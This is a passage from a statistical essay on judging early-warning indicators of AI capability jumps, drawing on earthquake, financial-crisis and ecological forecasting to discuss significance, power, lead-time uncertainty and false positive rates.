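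If the invented indicator had scored five hits out of five, its p-value would have been 0.043, just under the 5% threshold. The exact 95% interval for its hit rate would still have started at 48%, below the 53% expected by luck. The two results are compatible because the interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, while the one-sided test allows the full 5% at one end.

Earthquake forecasters have claimed the same hit count. In 1999, Kossobokov and colleagues reported that their algorithms had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with a p-value below 1%. They used the binomial formula, with an alarm fraction weighted by how often earthquakes had struck each place. With four hits out of five, the p-value is 1% or lower only if that fraction is about 22% or less.

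Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, object that the calculation ignores clustering in time. To show how much this can matter, they tested a simple rule which predicts that any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometers. To keep ordinary aftershocks from inflating the score, they counted a success only if no larger earthquake had struck nearby in the preceding 21 days. Between 2000 and 2004 the rule predicted 85 of 2,013 earthquakes. They then held the alarms fixed and shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times, and the highest number of successes in any shuffle was 48.

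The rule passed the test with a p-value below 0.001, although it uses only the fact that earthquakes cluster. Luen and Stark add that holding alarms fixed makes little sense when the alarms depend on earlier earthquakes, since different earthquakes would have set off different alarms. They recommend keeping the real events and comparing a method with a simple rule like this one.

The equivalent simple rule for AI would start an alarm after every capability jump. A fair test would score the indicator and this rule on the same record, but with five jumps they may differ by only one hit.

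### How often a good indicator would pass

To calculate the power of this test, the analyst finds the smallest number of hits that an indicator would reach by luck no more than 5% of the time, then works out how often a good indicator would reach that number.

With five jumps and an alarm fraction of 30%, luck produces three or more hits 16% of the time and four or more 3% of the time, so an indicator needs four hits to count as better than luck. An indicator with a true hit rate of 60%, twice what luck would give, gets four or more with a probability of 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 34%, which is the power of the test. With a true hit rate of 80%, the power is 74%.

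| Jumps | Hits needed, 30% under alarm | Power if true rate is 60% | Power if true rate is 80% | Hits needed, 50% under alarm | Power if true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 22% | 51% | impossible | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% | 41% | impossible | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 74% | 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 5 | 42% | 85% | 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 6 | 63% | 97% | 9 | 38% |
| 17 | 9 | 80% | over 99% | 13 | 76% |

At an alarm fraction of 50%, even a perfect score on four jumps has a p-value of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so no result could be significant and running the test would be pointless. With five jumps, only a perfect score is significant, and an indicator that truly catches 80% of jumps achieves that about a third of the time. The invented indicator, which was under alarm for 53% of its record, was in this position.

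Researchers often aim for 80% power. At a 30% alarm fraction and a true hit rate of 60%, reaching that takes 17 jumps, several times as many as the AI record is likely to contain. Power doesn't rise steadily with the number of jumps, because hits come in whole numbers. An eighteenth jump would raise the requirement from nine hits to ten and lower the power to 74%. The test is also harder to pass with four jumps than with three.

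Adding jumps from another domain can raise or lower the test's power. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of coding jumps, its alarms cover 30% of the record, and five coding jumps are available. By the same calculation, adding five robotics jumps that it also catches 80% of the time raises the power from 74% to 97%. If the indicator has no relation to robotics and catches those jumps only 30% of the time, the power falls to 50%. The indicator has to catch about 48% of the robotics jumps to keep the power at 74%, so adding them can lower the power even when it catches them somewhat more often than chance.

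Reducing the share of time under alarm often raises statistical power more than adding jumps does. With five jumps and a true hit rate of 80%, reducing that share from 50% to 30% raises power from 33% to 74%, provided the stricter threshold doesn't also lower the hit rate. If the share stays at 50%, doubling the number of jumps to ten raises power only to 38%.

### Searching until something fits

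The p-values so far apply to one indicator with a threshold chosen in advance. An analyst with a handful of jumps is more likely to have many candidate indicators, such as research spending, the share of code that AI writes, or the number of chips sold.

Suppose 20 worthless indicators are each under alarm half the time, independently. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five jumps, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. An analyst who reported only an indicator that caught all five would have a perfect hit rate and a p-value of 3%, even though searching 20 worthless indicators had nearly an even chance of producing that result.

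The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by the number of indicators, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. An indicator that raises alarms half the time would have to catch at least nine jumps without a miss. At a 30% alarm fraction, five hits out of five are just enough, with a p-value of 0.243%, but an indicator that catches 80% of jumps would catch all five only a third of the time. The problem is smaller when the indicators are related, because 20 measures of nearly the same thing amount to fewer than 20 separate attempts, but the analyst then has to estimate how many.

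Choosing a threshold after seeing the jumps also makes a worthless indicator more likely to appear significant. Suppose such an indicator raises an alarm whenever it is above the threshold, and the analyst tries every threshold and keeps the one with the lowest p-value. With five jumps, that p-value will be 5% or less about 17% of the time, more than three times as often as it should be. If the analyst does this for 20 independent worthless indicators, at least one will appear significant 97% of the time. Trying several warning windows or definitions of a jump would raise these error rates further.

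Setting everything in advance avoids the problem, but the analyst has often already seen the jumps. A valid test then has to account for the search by putting worthless indicators through the same tuning.

### A test that includes the tuning

El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013), in *Predicting financial crises*, built such tests for the signals approach, in which economists issue a warning when an indicator crosses a tuned threshold. They used a *bootstrap*, which creates many artificial records by resampling the real one. The resampling kept much of the real record's structure but broke any link between indicators and crises.

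The full account in von Schweinitz (2013), in *Modelling Macroeconomic Risk*, explains why they needed three designs:

- For 112 currency crises and 41 banking crises in 20 countries, they drew twelve-month blocks of the crisis record at random and joined them into new histories, then redrew the countries. Keeping blocks whole preserved much of the tendency of crises to come together.
- For costly booms in asset prices, which last several quarters, they simulated each country's booms from two facts about the previous quarter: whether that country was in a boom and how many countries were.
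- For the European debt crises, which all began near the end of the record, reshuffling made little sense. They kept the crises and simulated new indicators, each with a global and a national part.

They generated 10,000 artificial records for each application. For each record, they chose the thresholds again and recalculated the weights of a composite indicator, which combines the warnings from the individual indicators. The resulting scores show how well a set of worthless indicators does after the same tuning, and the real score has to be higher than nearly all of these scores.

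The scores are for usefulness, the measure from Alessi and Detken's loss function. Its maximum is 0.5 here, except for asset-price booms, where it is 0.4. For the composite indicators, the results were:

| Type of event | Usefulness in sample | p-value | Usefulness out of sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency crises | 0.168 | below 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| Banking crises | 0.176 | 0.002 | 0.125 | below 0.001 |
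| Asset-price booms | 0.149 | 0.010 | 0.197 | below 0.001 |
| European debt crises | 0.439 | below 0.001 | 0.362 | 0.386 |

"In sample" means that the same data was used for tuning and scoring. Out of sample, the thresholds were set using only earlier data or, for the debt crises, data from the other countries. All four composites passed in sample and three passed out of sample, but the composite for currency crises kept only a quarter of its usefulness. The composite for booms improved partly because one long boom before the 2007–08 financial crisis dominated the later years.

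In sample, each composite indicator was more useful than the best of its parts. Combining indicators also leaves one result to test instead of a list to search through, as long as the analyst fixes the method of combining them in advance. But when the researchers tuned for the lowest noise-to-signal ratio instead of for usefulness, the composites for banking and debt crises no longer passed in sample.

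A high score was not always statistically significant. In the debt-crisis data, foreign assets had a usefulness of 0.187, higher than any single indicator of currency crises. The p-value was 0.98, meaning that nearly all the simulated indicators did at least as well. The score came from lasting differences between countries, which the simulations reproduced, rather than from changes before the crises. Without the simulations, an analyst would have ranked foreign assets above indicators with a real connection to crises.

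El-Shagi and colleagues conclude that indicators significant in sample usually perform similarly well out of sample, but their results for currency crises are less encouraging. Ten of the 17 single indicators had an in-sample p-value below 5%, and five of those ten, including exports and foreign reserves, were no longer significant out of sample. Von Schweinitz points to the short test period, from 1996 to 2003, which was dominated by one wave of emerging-market crises. Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly…signals of currency crises*, re-examined similar indicators, selecting them on data from 1975 to 1995 and testing them on data from 1996 to 2002. Only four had predictive value in both periods.

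The European debt crises are the closest of these cases to the AI record. Five countries had crises, all late in the record and linked to one global shock. The composite's out-of-sample score of 0.362 was the highest in the study, yet simulated indicators matched or beat it 39% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a strict comparison, in which the simulations took as given the global course of events and the lasting differences between countries. Under a looser comparison, most of the indicators that had passed in sample also passed out of sample. With only one shock in the data, whether the indicators passed depended on which comparison the researchers considered fair.

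## How uncertain the lead time is

The invented indicator's four hits came 3, 5, 8 and 11 months after their alarms began, an average lead time of about seven months. A forecast of the next lead time is far more uncertain than that average, though readers may take the average as a forecast.

### The average and the next lead time

The mean of the four lead times is 6.75 months. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far individual values lie from the mean, is 3.5 months. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

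6.75 ± 3.18 × 3.5/√4

which runs from 1.2 to 12.3 months. The multiplier 3.18 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the analyst having estimated the standard deviation from the same four values. In a large sample the multiplier would be 1.96.

A *prediction interval* is a range built to contain the next value. It has to cover the variation of single lead times as well as the uncertainty in the mean, so the formula becomes

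6.75 ± 3.18 × 3.5 × √(1 + 1/4)

This gives a range of −5.7 to 19.2 months. A lead time can't be negative, but the range includes negative values because the formula assumes that lead times follow a symmetric bell curve with no lower limit.

Working with logarithms removes the negative values. The analyst averages the logarithms of the four lead times, calculates both intervals on that scale and converts the results back to months. This gives a typical lead time of 6.0 months, with a confidence interval of 2.4 to 14.9 months and a prediction interval of 0.8 to 45 months.

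The upper end is now impossible, because a hit in a twelve-month window can't have a lead time of 45 months. An analyst can keep the interval between 0 and 12 months by working with the logarithm of the ratio of the lead time to the time left in the window. The prediction interval then runs from 0.1 months to just under 12. This covers almost the whole window, so the four hits add almost nothing to what the scoring rule already implied about the next hit's lead time.

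### What ranks can show

Rank methods use only the order of the lead times, so they do not assume a bell curve on any scale. They still require the lead times to be independent and to come from the same distribution.

In the long run, half of all hits would have a lead time longer than the true median, so each observed lead time is equally likely to fall above or below it. The range from the shortest to the longest observed value misses the true median only if all n values fall on the same side, which has probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. For four hits, the range of 3 to 11 months covers the true median with probability 1 − 2/16, or 87.5%.

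If the next lead time comes from the same distribution as the four past ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from shortest to longest among the five. It falls outside the past range only if it is the shortest or the longest, so the probability that it falls inside is 60%. With n past hits, that probability is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The next table shows how both kinds of range change with the number of hits, if the standard deviation stays at 3.5 months:

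| Hits | 95% margin around the mean | 95% margin for the next lead time | Chance that the observed range covers the median | Chance that it contains the next lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.7 months | ±17.4 months | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | ±5.6 | ±12.5 | 87.5% | 60% |
| 5 | ±4.3 | ±10.6 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | ±2.5 | ±8.3 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 40 | ±1.1 | ±7.2 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The margin around the mean keeps shrinking as hits accumulate, but the margin for the next lead time never falls below about seven months, because individual lead times would vary even if an analyst knew the true mean and standard deviation exactly. Adding hits from other AI domains would therefore mostly improve the estimate of the average. If lead times in those domains are typically longer or shorter, the pooled average may not fit any domain.

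Rank methods ignore the order of the hits. If the four lead times had been 11, 8, 5 and 3 months in that order, the next might well be shorter than 3. Four independent lead times would decline steadily by chance only one time in 24 if their distribution were stable, so such a record would be a reason to doubt that it is. This could plausibly happen in AI, because faster research might shorten the time between a change in the indicator and the jump.

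### Why the bootstrap looks too precise

Bootstrapping the four lead times appears to avoid these assumptions. The analyst draws four values from the record, allowing repeats, takes their mean, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means runs from 4.0 to 9.5 months, half the width of the t-interval.

Most of that apparent precision is false. Resampled values vary around the sample's own mean, which always sits in the middle of the data. With four values, this makes the spread of the resampled means 13% too small. Unlike the multiplier of 3.18, resampling also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. If lead times follow a bell curve, a range this narrow contains the true mean only about 80% of the time.

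The bootstrap does worse as a forecast. A single draw from the record can only be 3, 5, 8 or 11 months, so the method gives zero probability to a lead time shorter than 3 months or longer than 11, whereas the rank argument gives 40%.

### Missed jumps, windows and dates

These ranges cover only the four hits. No alarm was active when the fifth jump came, so it has no lead time and the average leaves it out, even though the indicator was least useful for that jump. The four hits have a median lead time of 6.5 months and a mean of 6.75. If the miss counts as zero months' notice, the median for all five jumps is 5 months and the mean is 5.4.

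Leaving out misses can also reverse a comparison between indicators. An indicator that caught only one of five jumps, 11 months ahead, would have an average lead time of 11 months and look better than the invented one, even though its median notice over all five jumps would be zero.

The warning window also distorts the average lead time. It excludes every lead time longer than twelve months, and it makes chance hits look like real warnings. Hits by randomly placed alarms fall evenly across the window, so their average lead time is about six months, close to the invented indicator's 6.75 months.

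Uncertain dates add further error. Goldstein and colleagues note that dating a banking crisis requires judging when distress among banks becomes a full crisis. For example, *Leading Indicators of Currency and Banking Crises* (Ahec Šonje, 1999) dates Croatia's crisis to March 1998, when the country's fifth-largest bank failed, but puts its peak around the turn of the year. Dating the crisis to January 1999 instead would add ten months to the lead time of any signal that came before the bank failure.

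The dates of AI jumps can be disputed in the same way. An analyst could date a jump to the model's completion, its release or the first benchmark result, and a change of trend may take months to appear in the data. Random dating errors widen the spread of lead times, so the intervals partly reflect them. But if the analyst dates every jump too late, every lead time will be too long, and the intervals won't reflect that error.

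When a jump falls near the end of an alarm's window, dating it slightly later can lower the mean lead time. Suppose the jump that came 11 months after its alarm really came two months later, before any new alarm had begun. It would then fall outside the window and count as a miss, and the mean for the remaining hits would drop to 5.3 months, even though the only change was a longer gap between an alarm and a jump.

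### Open alarms and survival methods

Statisticians call an open alarm *censored*. If it began four months ago, the waiting time is longer than four months, but how much longer is unknown. If the analyst averages the lead times of the hits so far, recent alarms can contribute only short ones, which pulls the average down.

Survival methods, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a study ends, use the partial information from alarms that no jump has yet followed. The best known, the Kaplan–Meier method, looks at each recorded lead time. It takes the alarms observed for at least that long without an earlier jump and calculates the share that passed that point without one. Multiplying the shares up to a given time gives the estimated probability that no jump has come by then.

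Adding a four-month-old open alarm to the invented record makes nine. All nine lasted three months, and one jump came then, so the first share is 8/9. By five months the open alarm has dropped out and seven remain, so the next share is 6/7. The probability of no jump within twelve months is

8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 51%

The estimated chance of a jump within the window is therefore 49%. Counting the open alarm as false would have lowered it to 44%.

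This corrects the bias from open alarms. It can also relax the cap on lead times if the analyst keeps following alarms after twelve months. But some jump will eventually follow every alarm, so the analyst has to compare the result with the background rate. At a steady rate of five jumps in 180 months, a jump would follow 28% of randomly timed alarms within twelve months.

Survival methods can't account for a missed jump, because there is no alarm from which to measure its lead time. The estimate for the eight completed alarms would be the same whether the indicator had missed one jump or ten. These methods also don't add events, so the curve is still based on only four jumps, and any error in their dates carries over into the curve.

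They also assume that censored alarms had the same prospects as the others. This assumption fails if people act on the most alarming readings and the analyst then stops following those alarms. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes both warnings that prevent a crisis and warnings that cause one, so the direction of the error is unclear.

### The lead times published for currency crises

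Kaminsky and colleagues had far more crises to study than any analyst of AI jumps has events. *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) points out that scoring by a 24-month window treats a signal twelve months before a crisis the same as one a month before. The remedy was to report, for each indicator, the average time from its first signal in the window to the crisis.

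Across the 15 indicators of Kaminsky and colleagues, these averages run from 12 to 17 months. The table gives seven of them, as Ahec Šonje reproduces the results. The last column is a new calculation that counts each missed crisis as zero months' notice:

| Indicator | Crises with a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio | Average lead time | Average notice over all crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 57% | 0.19 | 17 months | 9.7 months |
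| Exports | 85% | 0.42 | 15 | 12.8 |
| Domestic credit relative to GDP | 56% | 0.62 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Real interest rate | 89% | 0.77 | 17 | 15.1 |
| Imports | 54% | 1.16 | 16 | 8.6 |
| Bank deposits | 49% | 1.20 | 15 | 7.4 |
| Ratio of lending to deposit rates | 67% | 1.69 | 13 | 8.7 |

The averages in Ahec Šonje's table come with no confidence interval, standard deviation or range, but a rough margin of error can be estimated for the real exchange rate. Edison lists 72 crises with real exchange rate data in the original results, so the indicator signaled before about 41 of them. If its lead times varied as much as values spread evenly over 24 months, the 95% margin around the average would be about two months either way. The margin would be wider if crises in several countries belonged to one wave. Even if the average were known to within two months, the next lead time could fall almost anywhere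 in the 24-month window.

Lead times hardly differ between good and bad indicators. The three indicators with noise-to-signal ratios above 1, which did worse than random signals, have an average lead time of 14.7 months, compared with 14.9 for the other twelve. It is therefore doubtful that the real exchange rate's 17-month lead time further confirms its predictive power, as Ahec Šonje believes.

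Chance alone would produce lead times of this length. An indicator with an independent 10% chance of signaling each month would give its first signal in the window about 17 months before the crisis, on average. Real signals tend to come in runs, so the comparison is only approximate.

The length of the signalling window caps the lead times in Ahec Šonje's results for Croatia. The window for the banking crisis was mostly twelve months, and five of the 18 indicators have a lead time of exactly twelve, so some of them may have begun to signal earlier. All 18 lead times come from that one crisis, so they show how the indicators differed from each other but can't be used to estimate how much any one indicator's lead time varies from crisis to crisis.

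### Reporting to someone who needs time to act

A government that needs six months to respond needs to know what share of all jumps the indicator flagged at least six months ahead, and has little use for an average lead time. In the invented record, that share was two jumps in five, or 40%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85%.

The report should compare that share with what chance would produce. Random alarms with the same coverage would give six months' notice of 27% of jumps on average, and of at least two of the five jumps 40% of the time. The rank argument also gives a forecast if the missed jump counts as zero months' notice. Six months lies between the third and fourth of the five lead times, ordered from shortest to longest, so the chance that the next jump comes with at least six months' notice is between about a third and a half.

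An official who has just received an alarm must also consider that no jump may follow. Of the eight alarms, two came at least six months before a jump, two came less than six months before one, and four were false. The share that gave enough time is therefore 25%, with an exact interval of 3% to 65%. The share followed by a jump changes as an alarm ages. It was four of the eight alarms at the start, but of the six that reached six months without a jump, two were then followed by one within the window.

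Lead times should be counted from the day the reading became available, not the day it describes. If the indicator's data came out three months late, the four lead times would shrink to 0, 2, 5 and 8 months, and the government would have enough time before only one jump in five. Without that delay, the shortest lead time among the hits is three months. Even then, an agency that needs three months to respond would have about a one-in-three chance of getting less notice than that before the next jump.

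## Simulations: how often a warning fires when nothing is coming

The ranges on hit rates and lead times are wide because history contains few jumps and nobody can rerun it. Researchers can get around this by simulating histories, choosing which ones contain a jump, and applying a detection method to all of them. They know the right answer for each history, so they can easily count the method's errors.

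Simulation helps most with quiet histories, those with no jump. A method's *false positive rate* is the share of quiet histories in which it reports a jump. If a method reported a jump in four of ten quiet periods in the real record, the exact 95% interval for its false positive rate would run from 12% to 74%. If it reported a jump in 400 of 1,000 simulated quiet histories, the interval would run from 37% to 43%.

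### A simulated doubling of AI progress

Ho and colleagues, who put 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, used simulations to test how quickly a sudden speed-up would show on that scale. In simulated histories without a speed-up, the capability of AI models rises along a straight line over the years, with random scatter from model to model. In the other histories, the line bends at some date, such as the start of 2027, and rises at least twice as steeply from then on.

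They also created benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily throughout. A model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. In the paper's example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The paper keeps only scores between 5% and 95%, since a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about capability.

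The detection method uses only the scores. It estimates each model's capability, focuses on the best models of their time, and fits a line with one bend, placed where the fit is best. It then divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it. A ratio above a threshold, such as two, counts as a detected acceleration.

With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began. Other settings changed the time to detection:

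| Change in the simulation | Effect on time to detection |
|---|---|
| Noise rises from half to four times the baseline | 4.1 times as long |
| All models accelerate, instead of a quarter of them | 27% faster |
| Pace rises fourfold, instead of twofold or eightfold | Slightly faster |

On average, the method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of observation.

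All of these figures are rough. The paper's main text describes accelerations of two, four and eight times, but its appendix lists 2.5 and five times. The share of models that speed up in the narrower scenario also differs between them, at 25% in one and 10% in the other.

### Why noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration

The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on this scale, or 0.09 units in two months. If the pace doubled, they would gain another 0.09 in those two months. In the paper's example settings, the scatter between models has a standard deviation of 0.05, over half of that extra gain. If the scatter were four times as large, it would be more than twice the extra gain, so a few strong releases could look like an acceleration and a few weak ones could hide a real one.

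A standard formula gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. If models appear at a steady rate, the error in a slope fitted over a period T is proportional to σ/T^1.5, where σ is the noise. If the noise is eight times as large, T must be 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long to keep the error the same. In the simulation, raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long.

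By the same formula, a larger acceleration should be much easier to detect. Ho and colleagues call it surprising that the size made so little difference. One possible reason is that the simulated benchmarks didn't get harder any faster after the acceleration. After a large acceleration, models would soon score above 95% on most of them, and the researchers discarded those scores. Another possible reason is that noise alone would have triggered some of the early detections, as it did in the quiet histories, and those detections don't depend on the size of the acceleration.

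### A delay, not a lead time

The two to three months are a *detection delay*, the time from the start of an acceleration until it shows in the data. This differs from a lead time, which is how far ahead of a jump an indicator gives warning. If the rate of progress doubles, a three-month delay means that six months' worth of ordinary progress has taken place before the acceleration is detected. If the rate rises eightfold, the same delay means two years' worth.

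In a public summary, Epoch AI describes the detection as reliable and as a possible early warning signal, without mentioning the false positives. The method could give early warning of an acceleration's later effects, but not of the acceleration itself. Ho and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate, and advise combining it with other evidence.

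That advice follows from the arithmetic. Suppose one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method catches every one. The probability that a reported acceleration is real would then be:

| False positive rate | Probability that a reported acceleration is real |
|---|---|
| 14% | 44% |
| 38% | 23% |
| 54% | 17% |

Watching several AI domains could raise or lower the false positive rate, depending on how many must show an acceleration before a warning fires. If three domains were independent and each had a false positive rate of 38%, at least one would show a false acceleration 76% of the time, but all three would do so only 5% of the time. Requiring an acceleration in all three would therefore remove most false positives, though it would also miss any acceleration confined to one domain. Real domains share many of the same AI models, so their errors would coincide more often than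 if they were independent.

Small changes in the data can also move a ratio across the threshold. On real AI history, the method gave 1.95, just short of the threshold of two. Lorica reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

### Methods for continual monitoring

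An analyst who checks for an acceleration every month has many chances to report a false one. If each check had a 5% false positive rate and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false report in a year would be 46%. Monthly checks share most of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest drawing on sequential testing, a branch of statistics that allows for repeated checks.

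A common sequential method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each month the analyst adds to a running total the amount by which progress exceeded its normal level, minus a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, it restarts from zero. If it passes a threshold, the analyst reports an acceleration. The table shows the approximate performance when monthly readings are independent and follow a bell curve, an acceleration raises their average by one standard deviation, and the allowance is half a standard deviation:

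| Threshold, in standard deviations | Average time to a false report | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months |

Each step up makes false reports nearly three times rarer and adds only two months of delay. Benchmark data would give worse results, because new models arrive irregularly and each month's best score usually depends on the previous month's.

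In its 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to curves that steepen continuously, and compared how well each predicted the following six months. One of the eight could bend, but only if the bend improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Epoch AI also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, a check it describes as approximate. These precautions should reduce false positives, but Epoch AI does not report a false positive rate from simulated data containing no acceleration.

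*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research that a company would cross when its models broke the baseline trend of progress. If auditors applied a rule like this with a false positive rate near 38%, companies would often have to adopt stricter safeguards because of noise.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports much lower false positive rates in simulations, 5% to 15% depending on noise, for a detector that looks for increasing acceleration. The detector caught 85% to 95% of the simulated cases. But Orban tested it only on artificial growth curves, which differ from those of Ho and colleagues, so the results don't show which detector would do better on real AI data.

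### Warning signs before ecological collapse

Ecologists have studied false positives closely because lakes, fisheries and coral reefs can deteriorate slowly and then collapse. In many models, a population near such a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its size varies more (rising variance) and each reading is more like the last (rising autocorrelation). Researchers use both changes as warning signs.

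Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often early warning signs are wrong. They used three data sets: a simulated population heading for collapse (40 readings), a laboratory population of water fleas (16 readings) and an Antarctic ice-core record of the approach to a glaciation (121 readings). They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then generated 500 artificial series from each model.

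They compared two indicators on these series, a rising trend in variance and a likelihood comparison, which measures how much more probable the data are under the tipping-point model than under the stable one. The first two columns of results give the false positive rate when the indicator must catch 90% of the approaching transitions. The last two give the share of transitions caught when the false positive rate is held to 5%.

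| Data set | False positives, variance | False positives, likelihood | Caught, variance | Caught, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

Warnings issued at random for 90% of all series would also have a false positive rate of 90%, so rising variance was no better than chance on the ice-core series and only slightly better on the water fleas. The likelihood comparison made no errors on the ice-core series, which had the most readings. However, the artificial series were generated by the same two models that this method compares, and Boettiger and Hastings describe their tests as a best case for both indicators.

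On the simulated population, the likelihood comparison detected far more transitions than variance did when false positives had to be rare, but variance gave slightly fewer false positives when the indicator had to detect 90% of transitions.

The usual significance test for a trend does little to prevent false alarms because it assumes independent readings. Researchers calculate variance and autocorrelation over moving windows, and neighboring windows share most of their data. With enough readings, the trend will be statistically significant whether or not a transition is coming. In one stable series, autocorrelation rose with a trend score of 0.7, where 1 means an unbroken rise. An analyst who smooths an AI indicator with a twelve-month moving average would face the same problem.

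### Why testing only on known jumps inflates an indicator

Boettiger and Hastings note that researchers had mostly tested warning signs on systems already known to be approaching a transition, and so had largely overlooked false positives. An AI analyst could overlook them too by examining only the year before each jump. In a hypothetical set of 100 separate one-year periods, five end in a jump. A warning indicator rises in four of those five, but also in 38 of the other 95. Its hit rate is 80%, but only four of its 42 rises, about 10%, come before a jump.

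Confusing these two percentages is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*. In a California trial, the prosecution's expert calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the description of the offender. The lower courts convicted the defendant, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so a match alone did not make the defendant's innocence improbable.

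Selecting known collapses also changes what the data look like beforehand. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulates a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. Births and deaths occur at random, but living conditions never change, so the population is not approaching a tipping point. In 266 runs, a chance series of losses took it below the critical size. The paper gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.

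The researchers compared the 500 readings before each of these collapses with a random sample of runs. Before many of the collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose much more strongly than in typical runs, although the population's conditions had not changed. A second model, with two stable population sizes above zero, gave the same result.

The run of losses itself produced the warning pattern. To collapse by chance, a population has to move quickly away from its normal size, which makes successive readings similar and raises the variance. Recovery was still more likely at that point, so a forecaster who predicted a collapse on seeing the pattern would usually have been wrong.

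AI data can produce the same illusion. Suppose monthly capability gains are independent and follow a bell curve around a steady average. An analyst divides the record into three-month blocks, calls the top 1% of blocks jumps, and dates each jump to the last month of its block. Gains in the two months before that date will average 1.5 standard deviations above the long-run average. This would look like a warning, but it arises because the analyst selected blocks with high gains.

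Ending the data earlier doesn't fully solve the problem. Boettiger and Hastings point out that nobody knows exactly where a chance run begins, and that an early cut-off could also remove a genuine warning. Their likelihood-based method found no false trend in any of the 266 cases, but they caution that the bias can still affect it. They recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, which AI history can't provide.

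An AI analyst can at least apply the indicator to the entire record, including stretches that looked promising but didn't lead to a jump. The alarm fraction already counts warnings during quiet periods. The analyst should date each jump to the start of the run that defines it and use only readings available before then.

### Late and missed detection

Besides producing false positives, tests can also miss a capability that exists. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models AI systems that become more dangerous by one level per time step, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at level 5. In this model, the probability that tests never detect the crossing is e^(−K), where K is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the top of the scale.

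With a sensitivity of 0.5 per level, K is 2.5 and the probability of missing the crossing is 8%. When the tests detect the crossing, they do so 1.5 steps late on average. Making them four times as sensitive cuts the lag to 0.5 steps. But if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, K falls to 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the probability of a miss rises to 41%, or to more than 80% if the threshold lies where testing is already sparse. These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false positives.

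*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) reports that the cost of testing an AI system on a task roughly doubles when the task would take a person twice as long, so an evaluator with a limited budget may drop the hardest tasks. In simulations of that choice, a weighted average of success rates detected the crossing late or not at all. A curve fitted to success rates at different task lengths showed no such lag, because it can estimate performance on longer tasks from results on shorter ones. The comparison favors the curve, since the simulated AI systems followed exactly that shape.

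Missed detection also distorts an indicator's score, because a correct alarm counts as false if nobody detects the jump that followed it.

### Whether real jumps resemble simulated ones

No simulation can establish how often a method would be wrong about real AI progress, because the simulated error rates depend on the researcher's assumptions. Ho and colleagues simulated one sharp bend, but Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that real accelerations may be more gradual. A gradual acceleration would probably take longer to detect, since the slope would change little at first. The simulation also assumed that noise follows a bell curve. The real data were compatible with this assumption on one statistical test but not on three others.

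Simulations are more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method gives many false positives even when its assumptions hold, there is little reason to trust it when they fail. A method that does well in simulations still has to be shown to work on real data.

The same limit applies to combining jumps from several domains. If a researcher programs an indicator to behave the same way before every jump in every simulated domain, adding domains will raise the power of a test. But that result follows from the assumption that the domains behave alike, and ecological models show that this assumption can be wrong. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews one model in which variance doesn't change before a top predator dies out, another in which it falls before a population collapses, and a third in which it rises but no abrupt change follows. If an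 analyst pooled collapses that follow rising variance with collapses that follow falling variance, the two patterns could cancel out and hide the signal in each group.

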